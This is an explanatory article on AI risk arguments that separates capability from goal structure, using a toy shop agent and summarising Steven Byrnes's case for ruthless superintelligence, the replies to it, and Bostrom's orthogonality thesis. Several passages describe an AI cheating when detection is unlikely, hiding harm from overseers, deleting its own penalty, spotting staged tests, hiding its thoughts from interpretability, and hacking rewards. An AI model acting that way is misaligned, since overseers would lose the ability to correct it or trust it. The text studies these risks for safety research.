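# Intelligence and ruthlessness in AI risk arguments: how capability differs from goal structure

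## What capability, goals and ruthlessness mean here

Arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on two properties that people often group under the word "intelligence". *Capability* is how well a system can find and carry out actions that achieve a given result. *Goal structure* is what a system aims for, how it weighs its aims against each other, and which actions it rules out. A system is *ruthless* if it is indifferent to others' welfare and to norms, except where they affect its own objective. Some researchers expect very capable AI to be ruthless by default, and others deny it. They disagree about how closely capability and goal structure are linked.

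The difference between capability and goals matters when explaining why something is harmless. It may be unable to do harm, or it may be able to and still not do so. Steven Byrnes's essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) gives the example of a dirt clod, which is harmless because it has no intelligence. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, including inventing new fields of knowledge.) A pharmacist knows how to poison many people but doesn't do it.

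AI developers face the same question when they argue that a system is safe to release. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, separate "inability" arguments, that AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, from "trustworthiness" arguments, that the systems behave well despite being able to do substantial harm. They also allow for arguments that outside controls restrain the systems, or that credible AI advisors vouch for them. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early arguments will probably rely on inability, but if capabilities keep growing, systems will eventually become too capable for those arguments to hold. After that, a developer needs either good controls or some knowledge of goal structure.

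### A shop agent with two plans

Take a software agent that runs a shop. It draws up plans, predicts what profit each would bring and what harm each would do to customers, and carries out the plan with the highest score, where

score = profit − w × harm.

The weight w is the amount of profit the agent will give up to avoid one unit of harm. Honest trading brings a profit of 100 and does no harm, while cheating the customers brings a profit of 130 and does 40 units of harm.

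A weak planner comes up with only the honest plan, so it trades honestly whatever its value of w. A strong planner comes up with both plans, and its choice depends on w. At w = 0, cheating scores 130 and honest trading scores 100, so the agent cheats. At w = 1, cheating scores only 130 − 40 = 90, so the agent trades honestly. The two plans score the same at w = 0.75, where the weighted harm (0.75 × 40 = 30) equals the extra profit from cheating.

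Capability here means how many plans the planner finds and how well it predicts their results. Goal structure is the rule that scores those plans. An engineer could replace either the planner or the scoring rule without changing the other. Someone who sees only the honest trading can't tell whether the planner or the scoring rule explains it.

### Ability, tendency and search

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition of capability from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that fits the shop well. Under this definition, a system has the capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The strong planner at w = 1 has the capability to cheat but never uses it, so a tester who only watched it work would miss that capability.

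An older definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) notes that this ability matters for control, because when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. The definition doesn't specify what the goals are. The claim that more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence is called the orthogonality thesis.

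People who test AI systems use the word *propensity* for what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published scoring guides for 28 propensities, including altruism, competitiveness and psychopathy. Propensities need a different mathematical model from capabilities. In standard test theory, the chance of success at a task rises steadily with ability. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the propensity falls within a band. Their example is a choice between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle bet is worth the most on average, and an agent can miss it by being too reckless or too cautious. In their tests on six families of language models,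 capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

But a propensity is still a summary of conduct. The weak planner and the strong planner at w = 1 both tend to trade honestly, and we can't infer the scoring rule from that tendency. To identify the rule, we have to examine how the system makes its choices.

The shop agent is an *optimiser*, a system that searches among options for the one that scores best on some measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the term more strictly: the search has to happen inside the system, using a measure that the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Under this definition, a thing's effects alone can't establish that it is an optimiser.

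The shop agent is also a *consequentialist* in the AI sense, meaning that it chooses actions by searching for those that lead to preferred future outcomes. (This is separate from the ethical theory of the same name, which is about which acts are right.) *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a chess program that looks many moves ahead as a consequentialist within a narrow domain. The program picks moves by their expected results but forecasts nothing beyond the board. People can chain results across domains. For example, someone might make a chess move to win a game, and through it a tournament, then use the prize money to rent a car to fetch milk. Some optimisers do no forecasting at all, such as a spell-checker that searches a dictionary for the closest match to a typed word.

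Neither term implies ruthlessness. The strong planner is equally consequentialist at w = 0 and w = 1, but at w = 1 it passes up 30 in profit to spare its customers.

### Where an AI's conduct comes from

A programmer could set w directly in the shop agent. Today's leading AI systems have no such setting, because their behavior comes from training.

A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI that developers first train to predict text, mostly written by people, and then train further. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The training algorithm adjusts the strengths of connections in a network after each mistake. Any aims the finished model has are somewhere in those connection strengths. The second stage, post-training, refines the model for use. The same report attributes a growing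 share of recent improvement to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used.

*Imitative learning* means training a system to predict what people would do and then having it do that. Pre-training works this way for text. A shop agent that learned from shopkeepers' records would trade honestly if the shopkeepers were honest and cheat if they were crooked. In either case, it would act without computing a harm score or weighing anything else.

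*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. For LLMs, the score may come from people's judgements of the model's answers, or from an automatic check that mathematics or code is correct. RL does not always produce a system that plans. A system that learns the video game Pong this way might just repeat moves that won before, without predicting what the next move will do. Arbital calls such a system "pseudoconsequentialist". Its moves still look as if it chose them in order to win, at least while the game stays the same.

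The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the score in reinforcement learning. The shop formula could serve as one, with the designers choosing w. But the trained system can end up with a different aim from the one the rule expresses. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things. Its designers find out which when they put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. *Reward hacking*, where a system earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, can happen even without such a mismatch. The rule usually measures a convenient stand-in for what they wanted.

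### Three changes to the shop

Suppose the designers set w = 1 but the agent's score counts only harm that somebody detects, and the chance of detection is 0.25. The expected penalty for cheating drops from 40 to 10, so cheating now scores 120 and beats honest trading. Honest trading would score higher only if the chance of detection were above 75%. The agent also has a reason to hide the harm, since cutting the chance of detection to zero would raise the score for cheating from 120 to 130. Concealment is therefore worth up to 10. This agent is ruthless despite the penalty for harm in its scoring rule, because harm affects its choice only through the risk of exposure. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning and planning algorithms to generally turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". The shop example doesn't establish whether they do, but it shows that a score that depends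 on detection can make an agent ruthless without anything like malice.

With w back at 1 and all harm counted, a better search lets the strong planner find a third plan, with a profit of 200 and a harm of 80. That plan scores 120 and wins. The scoring rule is the same as when the agent was honest, and the agent would still reject the original cheating plan, which scores 90. Yet it now does twice the harm that the ruthless agent did with two plans to choose from.

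The agent chooses a harmful plan when its extra profit over the best honest plan, divided by its harm, exceeds w. That ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, for cheating and 100/80, or 1.25, for the third plan. If the best honest plan stays the same, a wider search can raise the highest ratio but never lower it, so an agent with limited concern for others may avoid harmful plans for years and then find one whose ratio exceeds w. But a better search can also find better honest plans. If it had found an honest plan worth 150, the agent at w = 1 would have chosen that one, while an agent at w = 0 would still have chosen the third plan for its profit of 200.

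Experiments with small RL agents show both patterns. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty reward functions in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and compared each agent's score with its performance on the real task. They describe an agent's optimisation power as the effective range of policies open to it, and varied it mainly by changing model size. One traffic task rewarded average speed as a stand-in for short journeys. Smaller models let cars merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway could keep moving fast. Five of the nine reward functions led to poor results on the real task, and in four of those the results worsened suddenly.

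Like the shop at a low w, four of the nine counted the right things but gave one of them too little weight. One of these, which under-penalised lane changes, went wrong as models grew, and another, in the Atari game, went wrong when training ran longer. In a different version of the same game, which rewarded surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger models also scored more points at the real game. So more search power does not always make a flawed measure harmful, but where the harm appeared suddenly, the smaller models had shown little sign of it.

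The third change to the shop is a *side constraint*, a rule that excludes an action however large the gain. The agent first rules out every plan that harms customers and then picks the best of the rest, so it chooses honest trading even at w = 0.

| Plan | Profit | Harm | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1, counting only detected harm | With a side constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
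| Honest trading | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | allowed |
| Cheating | 130 | 40 | 130 | 90 | 120 | excluded |
| Third plan | 200 | 80 | 200 | 120 | 180 | excluded |

The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, on his view, one person may not kill another even when that is the only way to stop a third party from killing three people. A constraint therefore differs from a very strong dislike of killing, which would favour killing one person to prevent three killings. In the shop, an agent under a constraint against cheating won't cheat one customer to stop a rival from cheating three. Nozick left open whether a constraint may be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

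Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes constraints of this sort in the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave. For example, Claude should never give serious help to people seeking weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic describes these "hard constraints" as filters on the space of acceptable actions, which Claude does not weigh against other considerations. They restrict Claude's own actions and do not direct it to prevent similar acts by others, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude should therefore not undermine proper human oversight even to stop somebody else's bioweapons attack, and accepts this drawback for the sake of predictability. The document describes what Anthropic wants, and only tests can establish whether a trained model's choices follow it.

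Constraints also fail in their own ways. If the shop's rule forbids only the particular trick in the cheating plan, rather than harm in general, it still allows the third plan. Arbital warns that when designers block one way of reaching an outcome, the next-best way is often a very similar one that they didn't block. And an agent that predicts badly won't reject a plan if it doesn't foresee the harm, so here more capability would make the agent safer.

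### Four kinds of system

Some systems are simply unable to do the harm in question, like the weak planner.

Other systems are capable but do not pursue outcomes. A model might describe every swindle in the trade when asked, yet never choose an action to bring about a result. Eric Drexler, whose view Everitt and colleagues report, argues that AI could reach superhuman intelligence as a collection of automated research tools, none of which is an agent planning towards a goal. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with the worry of Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern that people will find it too tempting to turn tools into agents. Tools and agents are also hard to separate in principle. Someone can ask a question-answering system for a plan and then carry it out, and, as Arbital notes, a system that imitates a person who plans must represent the planning internally.

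The third group is capable and restrained. It includes the strong planner at w = 1, as long as it can choose only between the first two plans, and any strong planner under a well-specified side constraint. The last group is capable and ruthless. It includes the strong planner at w = 0 and the one that counts only detected harm. A ruthless system may do no damage in some settings. A ruthless shop agent trades honestly if the most profitable plan is honest, and Byrnes has no objection to ruthless consequentialists playing chess and designing chips.

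A system that can't find a way to cheat and one that chooses not to can have identical records. The weak planner at w = 0 and the strong planner at w = 1 both show a profit of 100 and a harm of 0 every month, but the weak planner starts to cheat if someone improves its search. Close supervision can also make a ruthless agent look restrained. With a 90% chance of detection, the agent that counts only detected harm scores cheating at 130 − 36 = 94, so it stays honest, which scores 100.

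Even for an agent known to count all harm, a clean record gives only limited information about w. If the agent turns down the cheating plan, w is at least 0.75, but a tester would need to offer something like the third plan to learn whether w reaches 1.25. The tester can hand the weak planner the cheating plan and see whether it accepts, without waiting for the agent's own search to improve, but this works only for plans the tester has thought of.

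## The dirt clod argument and the case for ruthlessness by default

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms to make future AI safe, expects artificial superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He made the case in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue between himself and an imaginary optimist. He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves it, and that doesn't care whether anyone, including its programmers and users, lives or dies.

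The optimist calls this a strange and very specific thing to expect, and Byrnes agrees. He says that a random thing, such as a dirt clod, is almost certainly not a ruthless sociopath.

### What the dirt clod shows

A thing needs some intelligence to be ruthless. A dirt clod has no objective and no way of choosing actions, so it can't sacrifice anyone to achieve one. But the example doesn't show that intelligence is enough to make something ruthless, since a pharmacist who could poison many people and doesn't is also intelligent.

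Counting objects doesn't help either. Suppose a thousand out of a billion objects are capable enough to run a company. If only one of the thousand is ruthless, a random object has a one-in-a-billion chance of being ruthless. If 999 of them are, the chance is still only about one in a million. Random objects are almost never ruthless in either case, so we can't infer from their harmlessness how many of the capable ones are ruthless.

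The optimist then switches from random objects to random minds. Byrnes asks how anyone would pick a mind at random. Some process produces each mind, and the share of ruthless minds depends on that process. The word "AI" covers A* search (a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network), the game-playing program MuZero, and LLMs. Byrnes thinks expecting two AI systems to be alike because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to be like a human because both are animals.

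A better reply from the optimist is that people and LLMs are the only minds anyone has met, and almost none of them are ruthless sociopaths. This evidence applies to ASI only if ASI would also have whatever keeps them from being ruthless. Byrnes thinks that LLMs got their restraint by imitating people, and that people got theirs from evolved social instincts. The AI he worries about, which he calls "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly an RL agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it. It might neither imitate people nor have social instincts.

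### How a capable system finds its actions

Byrnes's positive argument starts from the premise that such an AI could found a company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm. Random actions would almost never achieve this. If a project takes a hundred decisions in a row, and one option in ten is good enough each time, choosing at random succeeds once in 10^100 attempts. So something must explain how the AI finds the right actions, and Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice.

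One is consequentialism, which Byrnes associates mainly with RL and planning algorithms. Researchers designed these algorithms to maximise an objective by any means available. He concludes that they produce ruthless behaviour unless programmers go out of their way to prevent it, and says nobody knows how to do that.

The other explanation is imitative learning, which passes on people's restraint along with their skill. Byrnes attributes nearly all of today's LLMs' abilities to imitation, but one commenter thought he should be less sure of this now that developers use so much more RL.

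As evidence that search is ruthless by default, Byrnes cites people who built RL and planning systems before LLMs became dominant. His later FAQ, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), describes a graduate student who used simulated evolution to create a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program won by forfeit because it played moves so far away that the opposing program crashed.

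Cases like this show that a search will exploit any loophole in the scoring rule. They don't directly show indifference to people, because a tic-tac-toe program has no model of people. Byrnes argues in the FAQ that every RL and search system so far has had a sociopathic objective, and that these systems have been harmless because they couldn't do anything outside their narrow settings. Their programmers could fix each exploit as it turned up. In safety-case terms, developers have been relying on the systems' inability to cause harm.

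To get from exploits to callousness, Byrnes needs the further claim that a system is ruthless mainly because it lacks any concern of its own for whether people live or die. He makes this claim in reply to the objection that RL doesn't produce perfect maximisers. He agrees that it doesn't, and that trained agents can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences and want something other than the exact reward. But an AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous to us as one that wanted only paperclips.

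Byrnes can call ruthlessness very specific and still expect it because it is very rare among objects but could be common among systems that pursue goals skilfully. Most objects can't pursue anything, so they can't be ruthless. A system that already pursues goals skilfully only has to lack concern for others to be ruthless. Whether ruthlessness is common among such systems depends on how often training produces that concern.

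### From "it's bad to lie" to "it's bad to get caught lying"

Byrnes calls RL and planning algorithms "ruthless-ifiers", because they turn harmless-sounding objectives into alarming ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to maximise the probability that the human is happy, and one way to do that is to drug the human by force. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

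The two examples go wrong for different reasons. The objective about happiness leaves out nearly everything else people care about, such as consent, so a strong search can sacrifice those things. The rule about lying fails because nobody knows how to code a reward function that recognises every lie. The function has to respond to some sign of lying instead, such as a supervisor's verdict, so the agent is in the same position as the shop agent whose score counted only detected harm.

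Byrnes thinks an agent is unlikely to come to value honesty for its own sake, even though honest answers usually earn reward too. In the FAQ, he discusses a similar case in which an agent gets a reward whenever its supervisor smiles. The agent could end up wanting to be nice or wanting the supervisor to smile. He expects the second because a smile is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward and correlates with it better. These are reasons to expect training to favour one aim over another, but they don't prove that it always will.

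A penalty can also fail because it has never been applied. In most model-based RL, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no effect on the agent's current goals. If the shop agent had never been fined for cheating and understood its own code well enough, it might delete the fine before the fine could change its behaviour.

Greater intelligence would help the agent understand what its programmers meant, but Byrnes doesn't expect that to solve the problem. The FAQ illustrates this with aliens who arrive and tell us that they created us but made a mistake, because we were supposed to eat our children. They ask us to line up for the corrected gene. We would understand what the aliens had intended, but we would still fight them.

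### Rewards for honesty

One commenter on the dialogue expected future developers to mix several kinds of reward. Some would come from other AIs, as capable as the one in training, which would judge whether its behaviour was deceptive or unintended. The commenter compared this to human evolution, in which people did better if others thought they were good allies, and most people turned out not to be sociopaths.

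Byrnes replied with what he calls the strategy-stealing argument. Whatever a sincerely honest agent does to earn reward, a sufficiently smart ruthless agent can notice that it works and do the same. The honest agent therefore earns at most as much reward as the ruthless one, and less if the ruthless one can also cheat without the judges noticing.

He admits that human evolution looks like a counterexample. By the same reasoning, people with a single ruthless drive to have many grandchildren should have had more of them than people who fall in love. He answers that evolution had no way to build such a drive into the brain, and that people aren't good enough at long-term planning to use it effectively. He thinks neither obstacle would protect us from an AI trained with these rewards.

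The commenter answered that pretending has costs. If chances to cheat unseen are rare and the punishment is heavy, an agent that keeps looking for them might earn less than one that simply follows the rules. To put numbers on this, suppose that cheating earns 30 more than honesty when the judges miss it and 300 less when they catch it. If the chance that they catch it is p, the expected gain from cheating is

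30(1 − p) − 300p = 30 − 330p.

This is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that can identify moments when p is that low gains by cheating in them, while an agent that often misjudges them would earn more by always being honest. So the strategy-stealing argument depends on how well the agent can predict its judges. The commenter expects the judges to improve along with the agents.

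They also disagreed about how hard it is to keep up a pretence. The commenter thought maintaining two stories takes a lot of mental effort, and that people see through each other easily. Byrnes replied that we maintain two stories whenever we discuss the plot of a television show and then its actors. He thinks lying tires people emotionally because most of them aren't sociopaths. A capable AI could work out what its overseers would look for in a given situation and do that.

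An AI's overseers would have advantages over it that people don't have over each other. They could record everything it does, test it in staged situations and examine its internal workings (*interpretability*). Byrnes expects a smart AI to be able to tell staged situations from real ones. He accepts that interpretability may be an important exception to his argument, which assumes that nobody can read the AI's thoughts. But he says that if developers found the AI scheming, deleting it and repeating the training would produce another scheming AI, and using interpretability findings to train away the scheming would teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

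That reply assumes developers would repeat much the same training. If they could detect scheming reliably, they could compare training methods and keep the one that produced the least scheming. Reliable detection would therefore be more useful than Byrnes allows, although it would help only if one of the methods worked.

Byrnes also thinks that the comparison with evolution fails. Evolution shaped the brain's reward function by trying variations over many generations. AI programmers write the reward function themselves, and they can't feasibly repeat a full-scale training run millions of times to find a better one. The commenter doubted that this difference matters. In the commenter's view, people became decent because they were under pressure to seem like good allies, and similar pressure on AI would probably work too, whatever the details of the mechanism.

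### Planners that score promise-keeping

Another commenter questioned whether search has to be ruthless. A planner can't directly maximise anything in the world. It predicts a situation, represents it internally as z, and computes a score V(z). That score could depend on concepts the system has learned, such as obedience, loyalty or promise-keeping. Such a planner would still be a consequentialist, but it would use its abilities to find plans that kept its promises.

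If V tracked real promise-keeping, better search would make the agent better at keeping promises. But the commenter pointed out that a long search can find plans that score very highly for promise-keeping without keeping any promises, because they exploit errors in the system's concept or in its model of the world. Statisticians and economists call a simple form of this the optimiser's curse. Suppose a planner compares plans that are all equally good, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will look about 1.5 units better than it is, and the best-looking of a thousand about 3.2 units better. So a wider search makes the problem worse unless the estimates also improve.

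The commenter answered that this problem would ruin ordinary plans as well. An AI that runs a factory has to avoid plans that look good only because its model of the factory is wrong. To build any capable agent, developers will need planning methods that handle such errors, and those methods might also make social goals dependable.

In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes is less hopeful about using a learned model as a goal. One of his examples is a set of images that researchers generated in 2015 to maximise an image classifier's output. The images were bizarre, and they would have looked like random static without a rule that neighbouring pixels should be similar. He also imagines paying a resourceful person to get high scores from an LLM judge, and expects that after years of practice she would be an expert at tricking it.

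If the AI is wrong about how a machine in the factory works, the machine breaks down and the AI learns from it. But if it has a mistaken concept of promise-keeping, its plan can go exactly as predicted, and it won't discover the mistake unless the people it let down can correct it. Methods that let an AI learn from its failures in the factory won't necessarily fix this. General caution about plans unlike any it has tried before could help with both kinds of mistake.

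### LLMs and the sealed box

If LLMs get their abilities mainly from imitation, these problems with search don't apply to them in the same way. Byrnes is still pessimistic, because he sees only two possibilities. In the first, which he thinks is more likely, LLMs keep relying mainly on imitation and never get far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI reaches superintelligence. In the second, somebody modifies LLMs so that they can get far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require the full power of consequentialism. He expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

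The optimist objects that people don't get far beyond their training data either. Even the best experts add only a small step to what others have done, and LLMs can do that too. Byrnes replies that these small steps add up. We have the same brain design as our ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, yet humanity invented language, science and industry without anyone providing training data. He thinks an AI able to do the same would have a quadrillion-dollar market, so somebody will eventually build one.

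In the comments he turned this into a thought experiment. Millions of LLMs spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual environment. The test is whether they make the kind of scientific and technological progress that humanity made after 30,000 BC. To pass, they would have to invent new fields, and then further fields that built on those, without human input. Solving hard problems in fields that people had already developed wouldn't be enough.

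Byrnes considers whether LLMs could manage it by keeping their discoveries in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. He doubts this would work, because LLMs struggle with large amounts of interrelated material unlike anything in their training. He thinks the system would more likely have to keep updating its connection strengths, and something would then have to decide which new ideas to keep. If the LLMs kept whatever they judged to be right, he expects their errors would build up until the whole system went badly wrong. The selection would have to depend on results, and over the centuries its influence would outweigh what the models had learned from people. He concludes that ruthless agency would either go into the box or develop inside it, unless LLMs can't do the job, which is what he believes.

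One commenter thought this was an argument against bad imitation. People in the box would invent things without becoming ruthless, the commenter reasoned, so an AI that imitated people well enough should too. Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks an LLM can imitate Joe before and after the month, but not how he changes during it. In his view, an LLM trained on the diaries of a thousand such learners would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody had invented.

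The commenter suggested that good notes might make up for this. Byrnes asked him to imagine competent adults from a century before linear algebra, working one after another for an hour each and leaving notes for the next. Byrnes thinks they would never invent it, because each of them would need much more than an hour to learn the existing concepts, and nobody would have time to add a new one.

The people in this example fail because they can't learn for long enough. The example supports Byrnes's view that notes can't replace lasting learning, but it doesn't show that lasting learning makes a system ruthless. People with more than an hour would learn well and keep their social instincts.

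### Why only two explanations?

Several commenters asked why consequentialism and imitation should be the only options. Byrnes answered that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doesn't think it leads to ASI. He said that if another approach looked likely to get there, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess about the state of the field, but it doesn't prove that no third option exists.

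The commenter who proposed the honesty judges offered some alternatives. Developers could have a very capable LLM think about problems at great length, then train it on the best of what it wrote. Byrnes expects some of that writing to contain mistakes, which the model would become more confident in and build on each round until it produced nonsense. Developers could also write conventional programs that call LLMs at many points, but Byrnes thinks these would run into the limits of the context window as they built up new fields of knowledge.

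Both replies are about capability, as Byrnes pointed out. They are reasons to doubt that the alternatives would reach ASI, but they leave open whether an ASI built in one of these ways would be ruthless. He said it would perhaps be good news if training on an LLM's own thinking did lead to ASI, but added that the system might drift into bad aims along the way.

Another commenter noted that people constantly learn from things that surprise them, which seems to be neither imitation nor a search for good outcomes. But that kind of learning gives a system knowledge, and Byrnes's two explanations are about how a system finds actions. A mixture of imitation and search is a harder case for him. An LLM might first learn human-like aims by imitation and then use search to pursue them, which would make it a consequentialist with something like human goals.

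When asked what would change his mind, Byrnes described three results that would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pre-training, trained a model from scratch with RL on automatically checked tasks, and got something that wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model had so much RL that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, yet it still wasn't psychopathic. He might be confused if RL regularly produced results that the original model had almost no chance of reaching (such as one in 10^100), however cleverly people sampled from it. He cautioned that even then he might not change his mind, since he might find another explanation.

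### Ongoing character training

Developers can also train an LLM towards a particular character. One commenter hoped that this could produce AIs like very good scientists or entrepreneurs, who pursue ambitious goals but have the moral principles to avoid doing anything very dangerous. The commenter accepted that later RL might damage this character, but thought it more than 50% likely that the AIs would stay nice if character training continued during RL.

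Byrnes replied that an AI that kept inventing new fields would need more and more updates, until nearly all of its training came from after its release. He asked where the data for those updates would come from, since learning needs some kind of ground truth to keep it on track. In his view, that ground truth amounts to an objective function, so as the updates accumulate, they dilute the niceness from pre-training and the system ends up ruthlessly maximising the objective.

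The commenter answered that character training could have a permanent share of the updates. Suppose the original training counts as one unit and each later round adds another. After 99 rounds, the original training makes up 1% of the total, and its share keeps falling. But if a tenth of every round goes to character training, its share stays at about 10% or above, however many rounds there are. So Byrnes's point about dilution applies to a character that developers instil once at the start, but not in the same way to one they keep reinforcing.

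A steady share of character training doesn't guarantee that the AI's character will stay the same, though. Byrnes's question about the data applies here too, because somebody or something has to decide what honesty or caution requires in a field that didn't exist when the training began. The commenter suggested that the AI could check its own updates against its existing values, much as people interpret new experiences in light of what they already care about. That could work if the AI's values were good to begin with and its checks were reliable. If either had already drifted, the checks might reinforce the mistake.

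### The two camps

Byrnes distinguishes two groups of people who worry about AI. In the dialogue, he says the larger group puts the chance of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50%, and loosely associates it with Anthropic's employees and the effective altruism movement. This group sees ruthless ASI as an odd hypothetical, or as something careless programmers, bad actors or fierce competition might bring about. Its members worry at least as much about other dangers, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism and dictatorship. Byrnes belongs to the other group, which expects ruthless ASI by default and thinks even a 50% chance of survival is far too optimistic.

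Four months later, in June, Byrnes (2026) published *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, which put Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on one side and almost everyone who works on or studies LLMs on the other. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he said that he agreed with about 90% of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Byrnes argues in the June post that careful thought about the properties of ASI gives strong grounds to expect it to be ruthless unless there is a breakthrough, and that careful thought about the properties of current LLMs gives good grounds to think that existing techniques are adequate now and may well remain so.

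The second of these views often comes from experience with the models. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) is by someone who became less worried over about five years, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) contacted Byrnes after finding that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, had become surprisingly capable while still behaving in a friendly way. Byrnes thinks such observations are weak evidence about an ASI that wouldn't imitate people, because current systems mostly do.

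He criticises both sides in the June post. He rejects the idea that some true core of intelligence will come together inside an LLM and wake up. He attributes this idea to Yudkowsky and Soares, though he admits that his wording of it is unkind. Current LLMs are nice in some contexts and hostile or just weird in others. He thinks this supports the claim that future models might be badly misaligned, but not that they definitely will be. He also complains that LLM researchers expect LLMs to learn without limit some day but rarely explain how. Any process that makes this possible will need an objective, and he thinks the researchers haven't accounted for what maximising it would do.

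One reader of *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* objected to Byrnes's description of the LLM camp, saying that most people who are very worried about misalignment don't just blame haste or carelessness, but expect it to arise naturally and to be at least moderately hard to prevent. Byrnes softened his wording from "probably" to "often". Another reader thought that much of the dispute depends on whether anyone will choose to build the kind of ASI Byrnes has in mind, because LLMs or other systems with better safety properties might become capable enough to satisfy developers and remove the competitive pressure to go further.

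To prove that LLMs will definitely become ruthless, someone would have to show that every available remedy fails. Byrnes lists several that developers haven't fully tried, such as fixing the faulty training tasks that reward cheating, limiting the amount of RL, or having teams of conscientious experts spend hours judging each answer. He is "vaguely sympathetic" to the view that future LLMs trained with methods like today's might or might not turn out badly misaligned.

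Byrnes is more confident about AI that chooses its actions by RL and search, but he doesn't claim certainty there either. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he listed three arguments for expecting ruthless AI and said none of them is "an airtight proof". He considers the argument about training the strongest, ahead of the argument that global competition will reward the most ruthless systems. The FAQ compares building AGI with RL and search to space travel, which is terrifying but which people have learned to do. He thinks a safe way to build AGI like this probably exists, partly because people also choose their actions by RL and search and mostly aren't ruthless.

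## Whether high intelligence can go with any goal

Byrnes assumes that a highly capable AI could have aims that leave people out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known defence of this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses the word "orthogonal", which means at right angles, because he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point.

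He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. A search for good plans can serve any goal, just as the shop agent's planner would work with any scoring rule. So a superintelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate the digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent whose main goal was to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

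### Beliefs and desires

Bostrom compares his thesis to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. For example, someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Hume's view helps answer the objection that a very intelligent agent would work out what is right and then do it. If Hume was correct, the agent could work out what is right without wanting to do it.

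Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation, though. Even if some beliefs can move an agent to act, a highly intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might never form those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from a fuller sense of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

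### Possible, fairly likely, or likely by default

People often run together three claims about very intelligent AI:

- It could have goals that are terrible for us.
- There is a substantial chance that it will.
- It probably will, unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

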